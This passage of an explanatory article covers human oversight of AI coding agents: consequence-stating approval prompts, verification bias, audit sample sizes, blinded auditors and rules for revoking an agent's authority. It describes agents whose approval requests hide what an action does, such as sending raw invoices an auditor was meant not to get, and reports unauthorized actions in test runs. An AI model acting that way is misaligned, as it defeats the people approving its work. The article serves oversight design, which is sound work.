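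Code changes vary much more in size than slides do, so a limit on the number of changes would encourage developers to submit bigger ones. A limit on changed lines or on hours of review would avoid this. The team also has to decide what happens to changes above the limit. Holding them for review makes the backlog grow, while letting the agent clear them removes the human check.

A lighter workload may not be enough to make reviewers check, since rubber-stamping of high-risk changes at Vercel barely fell when reviewers had less to review. A team that limits reviewers' workloads should plant defects before and after introducing the limit to find out whether it helps.

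### Stating what an action will do

An approval prompt can look harmless because it shows only the last step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains raw invoices.

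*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that repeats the user's original restriction and states the consequence: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The interface links this statement to the logged events behind it and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. Eighty participants, 20 for each of four interfaces, made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

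| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two interfaces, the complete log and the consequence interface, contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of stating the consequence. After adjustment, people using the consequence interface approved unsafe requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The result favors the consequence interface but doesn't establish that it beats a complete log. Most of the improvement over an ordinary prompt came from giving people the facts,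 which took them about twice as long to read.

An interface can also make people more suspicious without improving their judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), different ways of presenting an AI's advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Hossain's results look better, because approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 points between the first and last interfaces, while approvals of legitimate ones fell by only 6.

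The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the analysis was exploratory. Every other request they saw was unsafe, which would keep people alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they are in most real work.

The statement also has to be correct. Participants saw correct statements, but in a separate test the software that would generate them missed about 11% of violations. In those cases, a reviewer who trusted the statement would have received another wrong all-clear. When the same software served as an automatic gate and blocked suspicious or unclear actions, one agent did something unauthorized in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

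For the login fix, a consequence statement might read, "Customers will stay logged in for 30 days, including on shared computers." The colleague can disagree with that without reading any code, which is hard to do with "ready to approve".

### Why checking only flags hides the misses

All of these controls apply to changes that a person reviews. If an agent's all-clear lets a change skip review, the team also needs to check some of the cleared changes. Checking the flags is not enough. In this invented example, an agent reviews 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective:

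| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Agent clears | 30 | 870 | 900 |

If people check only the 100 flagged changes, they find 70 real defects and 30 false alarms. The agent flagged every defect they know of, so its catch rate appears to be 100%, although it is really 70%. Because the false alarms are the only errors they can see, they may conclude that the agent is too cautious and adjust it to flag less, which would increase the number of unseen misses.

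Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when people who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which a scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 people. Of those, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among everyone who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found among them suggest about 50 in the whole group. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

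Even researchers who know about diagnostic testing make this mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias. Software companies are at least as likely to make it. For example, Anthropic's figure for incorrect findings covers only flagged items.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) reports a real case in which an AI would have passed such a check. A language model read 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements and labeled those offering remote work. Its positive labels were almost always right, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long ones were for better-paid jobs. A coding agent's misses could cluster similarly, since agents in CRBugBench missed more bugs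 in large changes.

### How many cleared changes to audit

The team can estimate the misses by having people thoroughly review a random sample of cleared changes. If it audits 90 of the 900, it should find about 3 defects. The sample is a tenth of the cleared changes, so 3 defects imply about 30 among all 900. Adding the 70 that the agent flagged gives 100 defects and the correct catch rate of 70%.

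A single audit of this size gives only a rough estimate. The sample has about an 18% chance of containing one defect or none, which would lead the team to estimate 10 misses or fewer. Even if the team finds exactly 3, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 85 defects among the cleared changes, so the agent's catch rate could be anywhere from 45% to 92%. One case can change the estimate substantially. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies after normal scans raises the estimated catch rate from 77% to 87%.

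A team may not need an exact estimate if it only wants to show that the defect rate is below some limit. If a share p of cleared changes is defective, the chance of auditing n of them and finding no defect is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the corresponding upper limit for a medical trial with no adverse events, which comes from setting this chance to 5% for 95% confidence:

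(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cleared changes are defective, the team needs to audit 299 of them at random and find no defects. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 audits with no defects.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. If n audits find nothing, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so np has to be about 3. After 300 clean audits, the limit is 3/300, or 1%.

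This many audits would take hundreds or thousands of hours of work and could take years to complete. The developers in Tufano's experiment took 42 minutes on average to review a small program from scratch. At that speed, 299 audits take about 210 hours and 3,000 take about 2,100, which is more than a year's work for one person. If Vercel audited one in ten of the roughly 230 changes a week that merge without human review in its largest repository, it would need about 13 weeks to reach 299 audits and two and a half years to reach 3,000. By then it would probably have replaced the model several times, so the early audits would describe an agent it no longer used.

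An agent's defect rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If 0.5% of its cleared changes are defective, it meets the 1% limit, but 299 audits will find at least one defect 78% of the time. The team can instead plan for 473 audits and allow one defect. It has to choose this in advance, because extending the sample until the result looks good lowers the confidence below 95%.

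The limit is also hard for current agents to meet. If 10% of changes are defective, an agent has to catch more than 90% of them to keep defects below 1% of what it clears. The best agent in CRBugBench caught about 72%. A team can more easily meet the limit for kinds of change that are rarely defective, such as exact reverts.

### Auditing riskier changes more heavily

A simple random sample spends most of its effort on harmless changes. Suppose that 100 of the 900 cleared changes affect payments or logins. A random sample of 90 would include only about ten of them. The team could instead audit 50 of those 100 and 40 of the other 800, and then give each result the right weight:

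| Cleared changes | Total | Audited | Defects found | Each audit stands for | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and logins | 100 | 50 | 4 | 2 changes | 8 |
| Everything else | 800 | 40 | 1 | 20 changes | 20 |

The estimate is 28 defects, or about 3% of the cleared changes. Without the weights, finding 5 defects in 90 audits would suggest a total of 50. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, a paper on software that identifies diseases in patient records, warns that deliberately sampling more of some cases gives inaccurate results unless the analysis adjusts for it.

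Heavier sampling of risky changes makes the overall estimate less stable. The single defect found among the other changes accounts for 20 of the 28. The estimate would be 8 if the auditors had found none there and 48 if they had found two. In Farahat's audit, one reading could represent 300 records. The team should therefore report the two groups separately and use the payment and login figure for decisions about payments and logins.

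The Wadsworth Center (2016) proposed a standard for cervical screening that requires laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the gynecologic slides that screeners read as negative. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and patients at higher risk of cancer. These second readings count towards the reader's workload limit, so a laboratory can't assign them to someone who has already reached it.

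### Keeping the agent's verdict from the auditors

An auditor who knows that the agent cleared a change may check it less carefully, like any other reviewer. In the earlier example, the sample of 90 contains about 3 defects. If auditors catch 60% of defects, they find 1.8 on average, and the team estimates 18 misses instead of 30. If they see the all-clear and their catch rate falls to 5%, they will most likely find nothing, and the audit will appear to confirm that the agent is safe.

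To hide the agent's verdict from the auditors, the team should remove the word "ready", the agent's comments, the approvals and any sign of whether the change has already merged. The team should also include some changes the agent flagged, because auditors can guess the verdict if the agent cleared every change in the audit.

*One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write notes from medical consultations, used such a mixture. A physician judged 30 possible errors without knowing that an earlier panel had accepted 21 of them as real and rejected 9. The researchers chose the 9 from the more serious-looking rejections so that the physician couldn't easily pick them out.

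Other information can also sway an auditor. Farahat's auditors decided whether a job was remote, and the study then compared pay. When one auditor could see the salary, their decisions followed pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden, though Farahat calls this suggestive, not conclusive. A code auditor might also go easier on a change by a senior colleague, as Microsoft's engineers did when rating code.

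### What an audit can miss

Auditors miss some defects even when they work blind. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out that researchers assume the definitive examination is nearly perfect, when it is often only the best one available. If auditors catch 60% of defects, 299 clean audits show only that fewer than about 1.7% of cleared changes are defective. The team would need 498 clean audits to show that fewer than 1% are.

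The team can estimate its auditors' catch rate by planting known defects in the audit. If the auditors find 60% of the planted defects, dividing the number of real defects they find by 0.6 gives a better estimate of the total. The estimate will still be too low if the planted defects are easier to find than the real ones.

An AI auditor would be cheaper, but it may miss certain kinds of faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model flagged 23 of 25 fabricated results, 21 of them for a sound reason. It missed every fault that could be found only by comparing many rows of data. A simple count of catches includes changes flagged for the wrong reason, so the team also has to read the auditor's explanations. As with second reviewers, a model related to the agent it audits would be a poor choice.

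Random sampling is also bad at finding a rare disaster. If one of the 900 cleared changes would expose every customer's data, an audit of 90 has a 10% chance of including it. The audit measures how often the agent is wrong, but the team still needs fixed rules to stop the agent from clearing the most dangerous changes alone.

Many teams count reverts and incidents instead of auditing, because it takes almost no effort. These counts include only the defects that somebody noticed, often months after the agent cleared the change. Breast screening programs can detect misses through interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one, but a security hole may cause no trouble until someone exploits it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a treatment is reported to have no adverse effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked and for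 how long. The same questions apply to a report of no incidents. When an incident does occur, it should still prompt the team to find out which agent or person cleared the change and to audit similar changes.

### When to narrow an agent's authority

A team should decide what a bad audit result will change before it sees one, because it will be tempted to explain the result away afterwards. The rules for cervical screening are a useful model because they take authority away in steps. A screener who fails a second test must have further training, and someone else must re-examine every new slide they screen until they pass another test. A screener who fails a third time must stop examining slides immediately.

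Suppose the team lets its agent clear a kind of change after 299 clean audits, then audits 90 cleared changes a month. It tolerates a defect rate of 1%. These rules would be reasonable:

| Audit result | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than three defects, none severe | Keeps the agent's authority and continues the audits |
| Three or more defects | Has people review every change of that kind until a new sample passes |
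| Two failed audits in a row, or two out of three | Withdraws the agent's authority for that kind of change |
| One severe defect | Suspends the authority at once and rechecks similar changes that the agent cleared |
| Auditors miss most of the planted defects | Discards the result and repeats the audit |

Setting the threshold at three reduces failures due to chance. An agent with a defect rate of exactly 1%, the limit, would fail a given audit only about 6% of the time. But an agent with a rate of 3.3%, as in the example, would fail only 58% of the time, so passing one audit is weak evidence that an agent is within the limit. The two-out-of-three rule resembles one in US federal regulations (eCFR) for laboratories that repeatedly fail proficiency tests. Over three audits, it would withdraw authority from the worse agent about 62% of the time and from the agent at the limit about 1% of the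 time.

A severe defect needs a stricter rule because the team can't wait for a second one to confirm the pattern. Suspending the agent's authority over login code takes some of reviewers' time, but leaving it in place could expose customers' accounts.

The team should also repeat the initial test when it changes the model, the prompt or the kinds of change the agent may clear. During the new audits, people can review changes of those kinds before they merge, without seeing the agent's verdict. These reviews protect the live code and also count towards the 299.
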